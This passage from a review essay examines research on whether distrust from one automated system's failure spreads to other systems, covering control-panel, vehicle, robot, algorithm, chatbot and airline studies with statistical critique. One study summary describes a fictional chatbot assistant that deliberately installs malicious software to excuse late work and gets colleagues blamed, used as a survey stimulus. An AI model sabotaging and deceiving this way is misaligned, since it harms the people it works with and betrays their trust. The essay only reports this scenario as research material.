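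But the studies that differed in participants' experience also differed in nearly everything else. The milk plant studies used different equipment and a different task from the gauge panel studies. Some of the drone studies that found system-wide trust used military cadets, who may have been somewhat familiar with such systems. As of 2022, Lopez and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether longer exposure changes how people divide their trust. Researchers could test this by having people use the eight-gauge panel for several weeks and checking whether they gradually stop doubting the seven good aids.

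Lopez and Pak also suggest that people's freedom in a task matters. Under time pressure, or with a second task to do, people may feel that they have to depend on the automation completely and can't spare the effort to judge each device separately. The smart-home task had no time limit and no penalty for mistakes, and trust in the sound rooms didn't clearly fall. But Rice and Geels found system-wide trust even after they removed the second task, and the pilots judged the drones separately while flying a combat mission. Workload may make the spillover worse, but it can't fully explain it.

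The devices also differ in how separate they are. A pump and a valve do different things, and operators can see the result of each in the flow of milk. Aids on a gauge panel all give the same kind of advice and probably seem to run on the same software. On the category-learning account, it would make sense for one bad aid to lower trust in the others until each had built up its own record. It is therefore puzzling that distrust remained even when people received information and feedback about the aids. Distrust also spread among drones with different colours and wing shapes, perhaps because people still saw each one as just another drone.

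Distrust that spreads from one system to others can also be justified. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. If one fails, the operator may be right to stop using all of them. In the gauge experiments, one aid's errors were unrelated to the others' accuracy, so the loss of trust in them was unjustified. But participants had to discover this themselves or believe the researchers.

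The best single explanation may be whether the task makes people keep track of individual devices. The pilots had to name the faulty drone and choose among the rest, and Lee and Moray's operators had to decide for each subsystem whether to take over. The gauge watchers needed only a general level of suspicion. To test this explanation, researchers could ask half the people at a gauge panel to report every few minutes which aid they would replace first. If distrust spread less from one aid to another in that group, the task's demands would explain at least part of the disagreement.

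### From a panel to a power plant

Studies using a panel of aids are weak evidence for how trust spreads between a self-driving car and a power plant, because several of the likely causes of spread on a panel disappear when the systems are far apart. Someone who watches a car turn into traffic won't later forget which of the two failed. They also aren't supervising both at once, so the car doesn't take attention away from the plant. This suggests less carry-over than the gauge studies found.

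Other differences point the opposite way. People at a gauge panel see the good aids perform again and again, whereas someone who has just watched a car fail may know nothing about how well power plants run. The experiments mostly measured trust after people had worked with all the devices, so they don't show how much people would trust a new device added to the panel after the failure. That situation would be closer to the one Jin and colleagues' participants faced when they rated an assembly line before seeing it run.

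People at a control panel can also act on their distrust by overruling an aid or taking over the pump, and they see what happens when they do. A driver who distrusts a car can likewise take the wheel, but a member of the public who distrusts an automated power plant usually can't test that opinion by running the plant. Unjustified distrust of a distant system could therefore last longer than unjustified distrust of a gauge, even if less distrust spreads to the distant system in the first place.

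## Studies that move people from one machine or task to another

Using one machine and later another is closer to the car-video experiment than watching several devices at once from a control panel, but few studies have tested it. One study moved people between two different vehicles, but both drove reliably, and very few people took part in its test of whether trust carried over. The others kept the same robot or AI system and changed its task. Their results suggest that trust in one task affects trust in the next, and one study found a larger effect when the tasks were similar.

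### From a car to a sidewalk vehicle

Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, had 48 people ride in two simulated automated vehicles: an ordinary car and a small personal vehicle that shares the sidewalk with pedestrians. Half rode in the car in the morning and the sidewalk vehicle in the afternoon, with a three-hour gap, and half did the reverse. All the riders wore a virtual-reality headset and sat on a platform that moved with the vehicle.

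The researchers told riders that both vehicles were completely reliable but asked them to watch the driving anyway. Riders could signal that they wanted to take over, but the signal had no effect because every drive was a recording. Each rider had chosen a defensive or an aggressive driving style beforehand, and both vehicles drove in that style.

Each session began with a briefing and a drive through empty streets. In the morning, riders then took one drive in ordinary traffic and one with harder decisions, such as whether to overtake. In the afternoon, half of them took two of the harder drives instead. After the briefing and after each drive, riders answered questions about the vehicle's reliability, its predictability, its developers' intentions, their own readiness to trust it and their overall trust in it.

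In the morning, two separate groups each rated a different vehicle, and nobody had yet changed vehicles. Trust rose similarly for both, and the type of vehicle had no significant effect. Hunter and colleagues take this as a sign that trust can grow "across different mobilities". But people may trust two vehicles equally just because both drive well, so equal trust isn't evidence of carry-over.

Comparing people by the order of their sessions is a better test. Some people rated the sidewalk vehicle without having seen another machine, while others had already ridden in the car. If the car raised trust in the sidewalk vehicle, the second group should have rated it higher, even before it moved.

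This comparison still can't fully isolate the effect of the car. The afternoon riders had also spent the morning getting used to the headset, the moving platform and the questions, and people who no longer feel nervous in a simulator may trust what it shows them a little more. A group that spent the morning in the simulator without an automated vehicle would have helped separate the two explanations.

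The comparison was also very small. For each driving style, Hunter and colleagues compared 6 afternoon riders with 12 morning riders. By the approximation used for the car-video groups, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 2.8 × √(1/6 + 1/12), or 1.4 standard deviations. They left out the other six afternoon riders for each style, who had the two harder drives. But the first two questionnaires came before the drives diverged, so they could have included those riders when analyzing those questionnaires. Combining the two driving styles as well would have put 24 people in each group and lowered the smallest detectable difference to about 0.8 standard deviations.

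The only significant differences were in what defensive riders thought of the developers' intentions.

| When riders answered | Sidewalk vehicle first | Sidewalk vehicle after the car | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the briefing | 5.7 | 6.6 | 0.023 |
| After empty streets | 5.9 | 6.7 | 0.059 |
| After ordinary traffic | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.040 |
| After harder decisions | 6.3 | 6.8 | 0.108 |

With five aspects of trust, four questionnaires and two driving styles, there were 40 comparisons. Two had p-values below 0.05, which is the number to expect on average if the car made no difference. The comparisons aren't independent because the same people answered repeatedly, so this doesn't prove that the result is due to chance. But an earlier analysis of some of the participants found that aggressive riders gave higher reliability ratings when they moved from the car to the sidewalk vehicle,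 while in the full analysis the car had no significant effect on aggressive riders.

Even if the result is real, it may reflect trust in the developers rather than spillover between machines. Two riders said they had assumed that the same people developed both vehicles. Anyone who assumes this is rating the same developers twice, so we would expect the first ride to influence the second rating. This fits trust transfer theory, in which people extend their trust in one party to another that they believe has business ties to it.

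In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 24 people who began with the car said that their trust had transferred to the sidewalk vehicle. Four said it hadn't, and one of them described the rides as "two completely different tasks". The other seven either didn't comment or were inaudible on the recording. These answers help show what connections people make, but someone who had enjoyed both rides could easily agree that trust had transferred. None of the vehicles failed, so the experiment can't show how a bad experience with the first machine affects trust in the second.

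### One robot with several tasks

Soh and colleagues did show people failures, but kept the machine the same. They used a household robot and a simulated car, each with 12 tasks. The robot either picked up objects or moved around a room, and the car either parked or dealt with traffic. Participants sorted the tasks by difficulty, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of them. After watching it attempt two other tasks, they rated the same three again.

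Participants watched two attempts, which either both succeeded or both failed. The researchers kept the failures mild so that people wouldn't lose all trust at once. The robot might miss the object or go to the wrong place, and the car might stop short of the parking space.

After people had watched the robot do some tasks, their trust in it for a new task of the same type differed from their trust in it for the watched tasks by an average of only 0.28 points. For a task of the other type, the difference was 1.78 points. Difficulty also mattered. In the driving simulator, after a success, trust differed from that for the watched tasks by 1.25 points for an easier task and 2.43 points for a harder one. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, as the researchers had expected, but the evidence for this wasn't clear.

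Soh and colleagues analysed the robot and the car as separate experiments, and ended by asking whether trust would transfer to a "new, but similar robot". Their data may already be relevant, because the reported sample sizes imply that the same 32 people saw both machines. If the records include the order, someone could check whether people who had just watched the robot fail gave the car lower initial ratings. With about 16 people in each group, this comparison could reliably detect only a difference of around one standard deviation or more. But the data are public, so it would be an easy place to start.

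### Trust as a function over tasks

Many computer models represent trust as a single number that goes up when a machine succeeds and down when it fails. Soh and colleagues instead represent it as a function that takes a task and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how much the person trusts the machine to do that task.

To cover tasks that nobody has rated, the researchers convert each task's description into 50 numbers, using a standard method that gives words with similar meanings similar numbers. The model then learns from participants' ratings how to place the tasks on a smaller map, where tasks that people trust in similar ways lie close together. In the Bayesian version, the similarity of two tasks depends on the distance d between them on this map:

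similarity = e^(−d²)

Two tasks at the same point have a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2.

When a person first watches the machine attempt task A, their trust in it for another task, B, changes as follows:

change for B = surprise at A × similarity of A and B

The surprise is positive after a success and negative after a failure, and it is larger if the person didn't expect the outcome. The model applies the change to an underlying score, then converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. It treats later observations in much the same way, adjusting for what the person has already learned. So if the robot fails to pick up a lemon, trust in its ability to pick up an apple should fall a lot, and trust in its ability to cross the room should hardly change.

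This rule is close to the category-learning formula, with similarity in place of the share of quality in common. Similarity is never negative here, so the rule cannot produce a contrast effect.

The rule also treats A and B symmetrically, so it can't by itself explain why trust passes more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. The researchers dealt with this by having the model assume that each person had already seen a machine succeed at some tasks and fail at others. They also built a neural network that learns from the data how to update trust, and a hybrid that adds a learned correction to the Bayesian rule.

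They then tested how well each model predicted the ratings of people it hadn't been trained on, and ratings for tasks it hadn't been trained on. The table gives the average error on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, robot | New people, car | New tasks, robot | New tasks, car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One trust score for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
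| Bayesian, similarity only | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Bayesian, with past experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid's errors were 13% to 27% smaller than those of the model with one trust score, but its predictions were still off by about one point on the original seven-point scale.

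For new people, similarity alone predicted trust little or no better than a single score, and most of the Bayesian model's improvement came from the imaginary past experience. The test also included the ratings people gave before they had watched anything. A model can predict those ratings well by learning which tasks people trust the robot with more, even if it predicts poorly how trust spreads. The results are therefore strong evidence that trust depends on the task, but weaker evidence for this particular rule of transfer.

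Word meanings can also be a poor guide to what people think. After the robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model gave it a trust score of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". Soh and colleagues note that the function could take in features of both the robot and the task, so in principle it could cover two different machines. To include both a car and an assembly line, though, researchers would probably need to ask people how similar they consider them.

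### Ability and intention

A machine can fail because it can't do the job or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people carry over their beliefs about a robot's capability separately from their beliefs about its intention. The study recruited 400 people online for a game with a simulated drone. Half thought a robot was choosing where the drone went, and half thought another player was. The results on transfer come from the 200 people in the robot group.

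Each person was randomly assigned a drone that coped well or badly with bad weather and that took risks or avoided them. They watched it search for targets in five scenarios, then decided whether to let it handle some mapping and some fire-fighting, without seeing how either turned out.

Mapping required the same ability to take photographs in bad weather, but the choice of location no longer involved risk. Fire-fighting required a new ability but a similar choice between safe and risky locations. The researchers measured how much people's ratings differed from those they had given after the search, on a scale from 0 to 1.

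| Belief about the drone | Difference between search and mapping | Difference between search and fire-fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How capable it is | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| How much risk it takes | 0.22 | 0.16 |

A smaller difference means more carry-over. As the researchers predicted, beliefs about ability carried over more to the task that needed the same ability (p = 0.02), and beliefs about risk carried over more to the task with a similar choice about risk (p < 0.01). The researchers state the second result in reverse, but their numbers support the prediction.

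The gaps are small, only 3 and 6 points out of 100. The measure is also crude, since someone who answers 50 to everything will seem to carry over every belief completely. Xie and colleagues don't report whether fire-fighting ratings differed between people who had seen a capable drone and those who had seen a poor one. That comparison would be more convincing because people got their drone at random.

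In this study, people's decisions depended on more than overall trust. People who preferred risky locations were more willing to hand control to a drone they thought would take risks, while cautious people were less willing. A statistical model explained the decisions better when it included ability, intention and people's own preferences as well as overall trust.

The same distinction could matter for the car videos, since doubts about a car's abilities and doubts about its makers' priorities could spread to different machines. Jin and colleagues asked about both performance and people's interests, but they analysed the total score. Separate scores could show whether one belief carried over without the other.

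### One AI system with three jobs

In the most recent of these studies, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

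Everyone did all three jobs in random order, with ten items in each, for a total of 7,200 trials. On each item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next item right. They also gave an estimate at the start of each job, before seeing the AI attempt it.

These starting estimates depended on what people had thought of the AI at the end of the previous job. In the main analysis, someone who ended one job with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3.0 points higher. In a simpler analysis, the increase was 4.3 points. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because people who are generally optimistic about AI will give high estimates in every job, which looks like carry-over. The main analysis adjusts for these differences in optimism, although it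 may not remove their effect completely.

The AI's actual accuracy gives stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled it and randomised the order of the jobs. Accuracy on one job predicted people's starting estimates for the next, but it added no predictive power once the analysis included their final estimates from the earlier job. So the AI's accuracy seems to have affected later estimates by shaping people's impression of the AI. However, the AI was always bad at grammar and always good at pictures, so the effect of its accuracy can't be fully separated from the effect of the job itself.

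Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between jobs as the rational response and the carry-over as a departure from it. This seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three jobs, and someone who has just watched it get most of the grammar wrong has some reason to expect less of its travel plans. In the category-learning formula, a carry-over of 0.3 means people think 30% of what makes the AI good at one job also applies to the next, which isn't absurd.

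#### Why the first impression lasts

The researchers also compared how people updated their estimates within each job with what Bayes' rule would require. They first needed to know how firmly each person held their starting belief, so they asked what the person would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. From this they calculated n₀, which treats the starting belief as if it rested on that many past answers. The Bayesian change after answer number t is then:

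change = (result − current estimate) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone first estimates that an AI is right 60% of the time, and gives that estimate as much weight as nine past answers. If the AI then gets its first answer right, their estimate should rise by (1 − 0.6) / (9 + 1), or 4 percentage points.

People moved in the right direction but only about half as far, so this person would typically have gone up by 2 points. The ratio was 0.52 in the strictest analysis and between 0.47 and 0.49 in the others. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because errors in n₀ make the Bayesian change a noisy predictor, which tends to lower the ratio. Many people gave inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions, so the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 updates.

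If people do update this slowly, spillover will last longer. Suppose two people finish one job 40 points apart and carry 30% of that gap into the next, starting it 12 points apart. If each person's starting belief carries as much weight as ten answers, Bayes' rule would leave them 6 points apart after both see the same ten answers from the AI. At half the Bayesian rate, they would still be 9 points apart.

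Those beliefs also affected behaviour. By the study's estimates, a belief 12 points higher would raise the chance of handing an item to the AI from 50% to about 55%.

The analysis of carry-over covers only the starting estimates, so it doesn't show whether a contrast effect appears later. The data are probably sufficient to check this. About 80 people should have gone straight to travel planning from the poor grammar checking, and about 80 from the good picture answers. If the first group ended up trusting the travel plans more, that would be a contrast effect within a single AI system.

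None of this shows transfer between systems, because the assistant stayed the same throughout. People who think they are dealing with one assistant have an obvious reason to carry an impression from one task to the next, but they don't have that reason when they move from a self-driving car to an assembly line. For evidence on different systems, Biswas and colleagues cite *One Bad Apple* (2024), the experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues linked this to a loss of confidence in how well people and AI can work together. Such a loss could affect trust in machines that have nothing else in common, but perhaps only in those that people expect to work with.

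### Changing brands

One of the most obvious reasons to judge one machine by another is that the same company made both. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people online to a car that drives itself in some conditions. They varied what people read about the car's reliability and its brand's reputation, which was below average, average or above average. Both affected trust.

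A brand's reputation partly reflects people's experience with its other products, so this result is consistent with trust passing from a company's older cars to its automated ones. But the researchers gave participants the reputation, and participants didn't use one product and then another. Participants also didn't do this in *Brand Perception and Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Brands in Japan*, a survey covering 25 brands from Asia, Europe and the United States. They trusted Japanese companies most and tended to trust brands they recognised. This shows that people trust some self-driving cars more than others even before riding in one, but not how a bad ride with one brand affects trust in another.

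No published experiment appears to have given people a bad ride in one company's automated car and then a ride in another's. This would be worth testing, because one company's failure could either lower or raise trust in its rivals. There also seems to be no published experiment in which people use a faulty lane-keeping system and then ride in a fully driverless car.

### Where similarity stops helping

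The studies that included failures kept the machine the same, and the one that changed the machine had no failures.

| Study | What changed | Did some people see poor performance first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunter and colleagues | Vehicle, surroundings and task | No |
| Soh and colleagues | Task | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | Task | Yes |
| Biswas and colleagues | Task | Yes |

Within one machine, the similarity of two tasks helps explain how much trust moves between them, but probably not fully. Checking grammar and answering questions about pictures have little in common, yet people carried over about 30% of their opinion of the AI. They may have thought of it as one assistant, or a poor performance may have made them think less of AI in general. The first explanation predicts little spillover from a car to an assembly line, and the second a fair amount.

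Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the three-job experiment and telling half the participants that each job used a different company's AI. In that half, the carry-over of 0.3 should nearly vanish if it depended on people thinking of the AI as one assistant, and barely change if it came from their opinion of AI in general. Judging by the precision of the original estimate, 240 people would be just enough to detect a fall from 0.3 to about 0.06. Researchers could also test physical machines, though this would be harder, by having people watch a warehouse robot drop parcels and then ride in an automated shuttle, while a control group went straight to the shuttle.

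## Experiments in which people learn of one system's failure

Most people hear about machine failures in the news and never deal with the machine themselves. In several experiments, researchers recreate this by describing or showing one system's failure, then asking people about other systems they haven't seen at work. People usually come to think worse of the other systems too (carry-over). It's often hard to say how much worse, because some of these experiments have no control group of people who didn't learn of a failure.

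### Two states and their algorithms

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, most of them about government benefits, with 3,724 people in total. In Study 1a, 205 people read a news article about Arkansas in which either an algorithm or a person had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Those who read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Those who read about the person rated a person in Kentucky.

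The average was 5.32 for Kentucky's algorithm and 4.84 for Kentucky's human (p = 0.01). The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (4.81 versus 4.30, Study 1b) and among 202 people who had trained or worked in technology (5.30 versus 4.78, Study 1c). Each gap is about a third of a standard deviation.

Longoni and colleagues conclude that people generalise an algorithm's failure more than a person's, and they call this "algorithmic transference". But everyone in Studies 1a to 1c read about a failure, so the gap could come from two places:

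reported gap = gap before any failure + extra carry-over for algorithms

If people already thought Kentucky's algorithm was 0.48 points more likely to err than Kentucky's human, then the news from Arkansas changed both ratings by the same amount, which may have been zero.

Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they knew nothing about how well either performed. This suggests that trust in the two differs little before any failure. But that research was about whose advice to take, and people may be warier of an algorithm that decides how much care a disabled person gets.

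In several later studies, the researchers tried to even out people's expectations by telling everyone that 35 to 40% of benefits calculations are inaccurate. But the figure covers all calculations, so people could still assume that algorithms make most of the mistakes. With this information, the gap in Study 2 was 0.55 standard deviations (5.44 against 4.77).

### Perceived homogeneity

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by perceived homogeneity, the belief that the members of a group are much alike. People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own, and algorithms are such a group. If all algorithms seem alike, one algorithm's failure is evidence about the rest.

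In Study 2, 502 people predicted whether another state's algorithm or employee would make mistakes, then rated how similar they thought the algorithms or people who do this work are. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and people scored 4.46, a difference of 1.14 points. Each extra point of similarity went with about 0.42 points more expected error, which gives:

part of the gap linked to homogeneity = 1.14 × 0.42 ≈ 0.48

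That is most of the total gap of 0.67. Participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored higher generalised about as much as those who scored lower.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because people rated similarity after making their prediction. Someone who has just said that a second algorithm will probably fail may rate algorithms as similar in order to be consistent with that prediction.

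Study 3 avoids this problem by varying how similar the algorithms seemed. Half of the 403 participants read that different states use different contractors, so the algorithms (or people) making these decisions have very little in common. The table gives the average expected error.

| What people read about the group | Another algorithm | Another person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.28 | 4.39 |
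| Its members have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The note lowered the rating for the algorithm by 0.64 points, about half a standard deviation (p = 0.001), and left the rating for the person almost unchanged. The remaining 0.19-point gap between the two ratings was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.55 points.

This is the best evidence of carry-over in the paper. Both groups in the algorithm column had read about the same failure by the same algorithm, so a general dislike of algorithms can't explain why their ratings differed. The main weakness is that people read in the note that it "would be hard to group these algorithms", which more or less gave them the answer. Hearing about specialised contractors might also have reassured people whether or not they had read about a failure. Giving the note to people who hadn't read about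 one would have tested this.

If perceived homogeneity explains the spillover, successes should spill over too. Someone who thinks all algorithms are alike should have higher expectations of Kentucky's algorithm after reading that Arkansas's works perfectly. Longoni and colleagues tested only the effect of failures.

### Oversight, brands and willingness to apply

In Study 4, the gap between algorithms and people was significant only among participants whose self-rated discomfort with new technology was above about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. These participants may generalise more from a failure, or they may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes all along.

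The same doubt applies to Study 5, which tested human oversight. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, people rated an Ohio algorithm 5.39 on average if it worked alone and 4.30 if it assisted a human who made the final decision. The researchers say that oversight eliminates the transfer, but people would probably expect fewer mistakes from a supervised algorithm even if they had never heard of the Michigan failure.

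In Study 7, people who heard about a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A shared technology may therefore spread distrust more than a shared line of business does, although this study also lacked a comparison group that was not told of a scandal.

The researchers also asked whether people would apply for benefits they needed. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", parents who read about a failed algorithm averaged 3.97 for a state that used an algorithm, while those who read about a failed employee averaged 2.93 for a state that used a person. Expected errors accounted for only about 30% of this difference, and for about a quarter in two similar studies. The rest was quite possibly due to a plain preference for dealing with a human.

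### A chatbot that sabotages its colleagues

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison without wrongdoing. In Study 1, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In the bad version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for late work, and colleagues got into trouble as a result. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software and the office carried on as usual.

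People then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law after someone in authority had told them not to. For chatbots in general, the average rating was 2.74 out of 7 after the neutral story and 3.93 after the bad one. For human assistants in general, the averages were 2.67 and 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

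In Study 2, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the groups were much broader: AIs in general and humans in general. This time the bad story made people expect more misconduct from AIs (2.51 against 3.61) but not from humans (4.05 against 4.15, p = 0.99). The difference between the two groups was significant (p < 0.001).

Dividing the increase for the group by the increase for the assistant itself gives a rough measure of how much spread.

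| Who misbehaved | Increase for the assistant | Group | Increase for the group | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human assistant | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI called Ezal | 2.79 | AIs in general | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human called Ezal | 2.88 | Humans in general | 0.10 | 3% |

By this measure, the effect of misconduct spread about twice as much among chatbots as among human assistants in Study 1, even though Manoli and colleagues found no clear difference in the raw increases. The share fell for both AIs and humans in the second study, which asked about broader groups. That drop may not be due to the broader groups alone, because the researchers also named the assistant and had everyone rate both humans and AIs.

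Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more homogeneous than humans, but they didn't measure this. A difference in experience could explain the result equally well. Adults have met thousands of people and have a settled view of human nature, so one more saboteur hardly changes it. They have met far fewer AIs. If this is the reason, the spillover from one AI to others should shrink as people get used to AIs, even if they still think AIs are all alike.

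These ratings also measure moral judgement, which is only loosely related to trust in a machine. Someone may think chatbots would never sabotage an office and still not trust them to add numbers correctly. Because the story was about bad intentions, the results may not apply to a car that turns into traffic by mistake.

People were also rating a category that included the offender, and the inclusion/exclusion model predicts carry-over in that case. Manoli and colleagues didn't ask about another particular chatbot, so their results don't show whether one chatbot's misconduct would lower or raise trust in a rival.

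### Algorithms with unrelated jobs

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, found that one poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. They also asked whether the effect depends on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

Of the software experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a car's failure affects trust in an assembly line. The algorithms did different jobs, and the experiment measured willingness to use them, which is closer to reliance than a rating of their morals is. But the participants knew that all the systems were algorithms.

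*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites this experiment and Manoli and colleagues' as signs that spillover is "a robust phenomenon". That conclusion seems premature, since one measured willingness to use algorithms and the other measured expected misconduct.

### Oxygen masks on an airliner

The gauge experiments, in which one bad aid lowered trust in good ones, led some of the same researchers to ask whether airline passengers would react similarly. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some imagined that an alarm went off, the oxygen masks fell, and the pilot explained that the automation controlling the masks had failed and there was no emergency. The others imagined an uneventful flight.

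On a scale from −3 to +3, everyone rated their trust in the automation behind five devices: the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen. Average trust in the five was about 0.6 standard deviations lower after the failure (p = 0.003). Trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, repeated the scenario with 392 people in India and the United States, and added the pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive to the list. When the researchers left the masks out of the analysis, trust in everything and everyone else was still about 0.9 standard deviations lower after the failure (p < 0.001). Americans reacted more strongly than Indians.

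These are the largest effects in this group of experiments, and they don't seem to depend on the devices being similar or working together. A mask dispenser isn't much like landing gear, and neither needs the other to work. They do share an aircraft and an airline, which fits trust transfer theory.

The passengers' reaction makes some sense, although Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical". The same airline maintains the masks and the flaps, and all the passengers know about the aircraft's condition is that the airline let a piece of safety equipment fail.

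Fear probably contributed too. People who imagined the failure felt much worse about the flight, and among Indian participants these feelings accounted for about half of the link between the failure and lower trust in the other devices. Mehta and Rice measured feelings and trust in the same survey, so distrust may have caused some of the bad feelings. If fear is a large part of the effect, much of the effect should fade once the passengers are safely home. Very little should remain after a week, which was the gap in the car-video experiment.

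On the aircraft, distrust spread from a machine to people, but it may spread less often from people to machines. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who was supported by an AI system. The technician's mistakes lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. With about 110 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a small effect is possible. People may have seen no reason to blame the AI for what the technician did, whereas an airline's managers and mechanics are responsible for its masks.

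### A hacked car

In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues showed people the failure as well as describing it. In Experiment 1, 163 people in the UK read a review of a self-driving car called Vehicle X, then watched an animation of a journey from inside it. The car dealt safely with a bus four times. The fifth time, the dashboard malfunctioned and an alarm beeped, which the researchers told participants was a cyber attack. Half the participants then read that the company had responded well, and the other half read that it had responded badly.

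| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in Vehicle X | 79.7 | 34.2 |
| Trust in the company behind it | 69.6 | 33.2 |
| Trust in self-driving cars in general | 36.6 | 41.1 |
| Likelihood of using self-driving cars in general | 49.8 | 42.6 |

Trust in the company fell nearly as much as trust in the car. This is unsurprising, since the company was responsible for the car's security and half the participants had just read about the company's poor response.

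Trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly (p = 0.005). Nobody watched a journey without an attack, so the four safe encounters with the bus may have raised trust in the technology by more than the attack lowered it. The rise also resembles a contrast effect, in which other cars seem safer than the hacked one, but people became less willing to use self-driving cars (p < 0.001), which is hard to explain if the attack had made the other cars look better.

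The company's response provides a fairer test, because the researchers assigned it at random. People who had read about a good response rated their trust in other self-driving cars at about 47 on average, while those who had read about a bad one rated it at about 35 (p = 0.007). The gap for Vehicle X was about 19 points, so roughly 60% of the effect carried over to other companies' cars. It's unclear whether the good response raised trust or the bad one lowered it.

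Marcinkiewicz and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan. The company's response had a weaker effect on trust in other self-driving cars, about 0.2 standard deviations compared with 0.4 before, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They tentatively interpret this as a sign that people's trust was specific to one system. The data seem more consistent with a small amount of carry-over, because the difference was in the same direction as before and the bad response significantly reduced people's intention to use any self-driving car (p = 0.013).

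### Why the car videos gave a different result

The people in the car-video experiment also rated a second system before seeing it work, and those who had seen bad cars rated it about the same as those who had seen good ones. One likely reason this result differs from those in this section is that the second system in these experiments nearly always shared an obvious label with the one that failed. It was another algorithm, another chatbot, another self-driving car or another part of the same aircraft. The only label that covers both a car and a power plant is "cyber-physical system", which hardly anyone uses.

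Longoni and colleagues' Study 3 supports this explanation, since people generalised less when they read that the algorithms had little in common. The drop from 63% to 39% when Manoli and colleagues moved from chatbots to AIs in general also supports it. The share would presumably be lower still for a category broad enough to include power plants.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The gaps between algorithms and people in Studies 1a to 1c were about 0.35 standard deviations, far too small for the car-video experiment to detect reliably.

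Timing matters more for the contrast effect, which appeared only after people had watched the assembly line work. In the experiments on algorithms, chatbots and aircraft, participants never saw the second system work. People judging Kentucky's algorithm had only their opinion of algorithms in general to go on, and they had just learned of a bad one. If they had then watched Kentucky's algorithm get 50 calculations right, they might have ended up trusting it more than people who hadn't been told about Arkansas's. Category learning predicts instead that the gap in trust would shrink but not reverse. Measuring trust before and after those 50 calculations could show which happens, but no one seems to have run such an experiment with two systems that share a label.

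These surveys probably exaggerate carry-over. A participant reads about one failure and, a minute later, answers a question about a similar system. The failure is almost the only relevant information they have, and the order of the questions suggests they should use it. People who read about a failed algorithm in the newspaper also know other things about algorithms, and most will never think about a similar one such as Kentucky's.

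## What followed real accidents and product recalls

Polls taken around real accidents avoid one weakness of the experiments with written accounts, because pollsters don't describe a failure to people right before questioning them. Americans' opinion of self-driving cars in general fell after a fatal crash in 2018, but fear of them nationwide didn't rise after a serious accident in 2023. None of these polls asked about a rival company's cars both before and after an accident, so they can't show directly how trust in those cars changed. Recalls of ordinary products provide better evidence about rivals.

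### The death in Tempe

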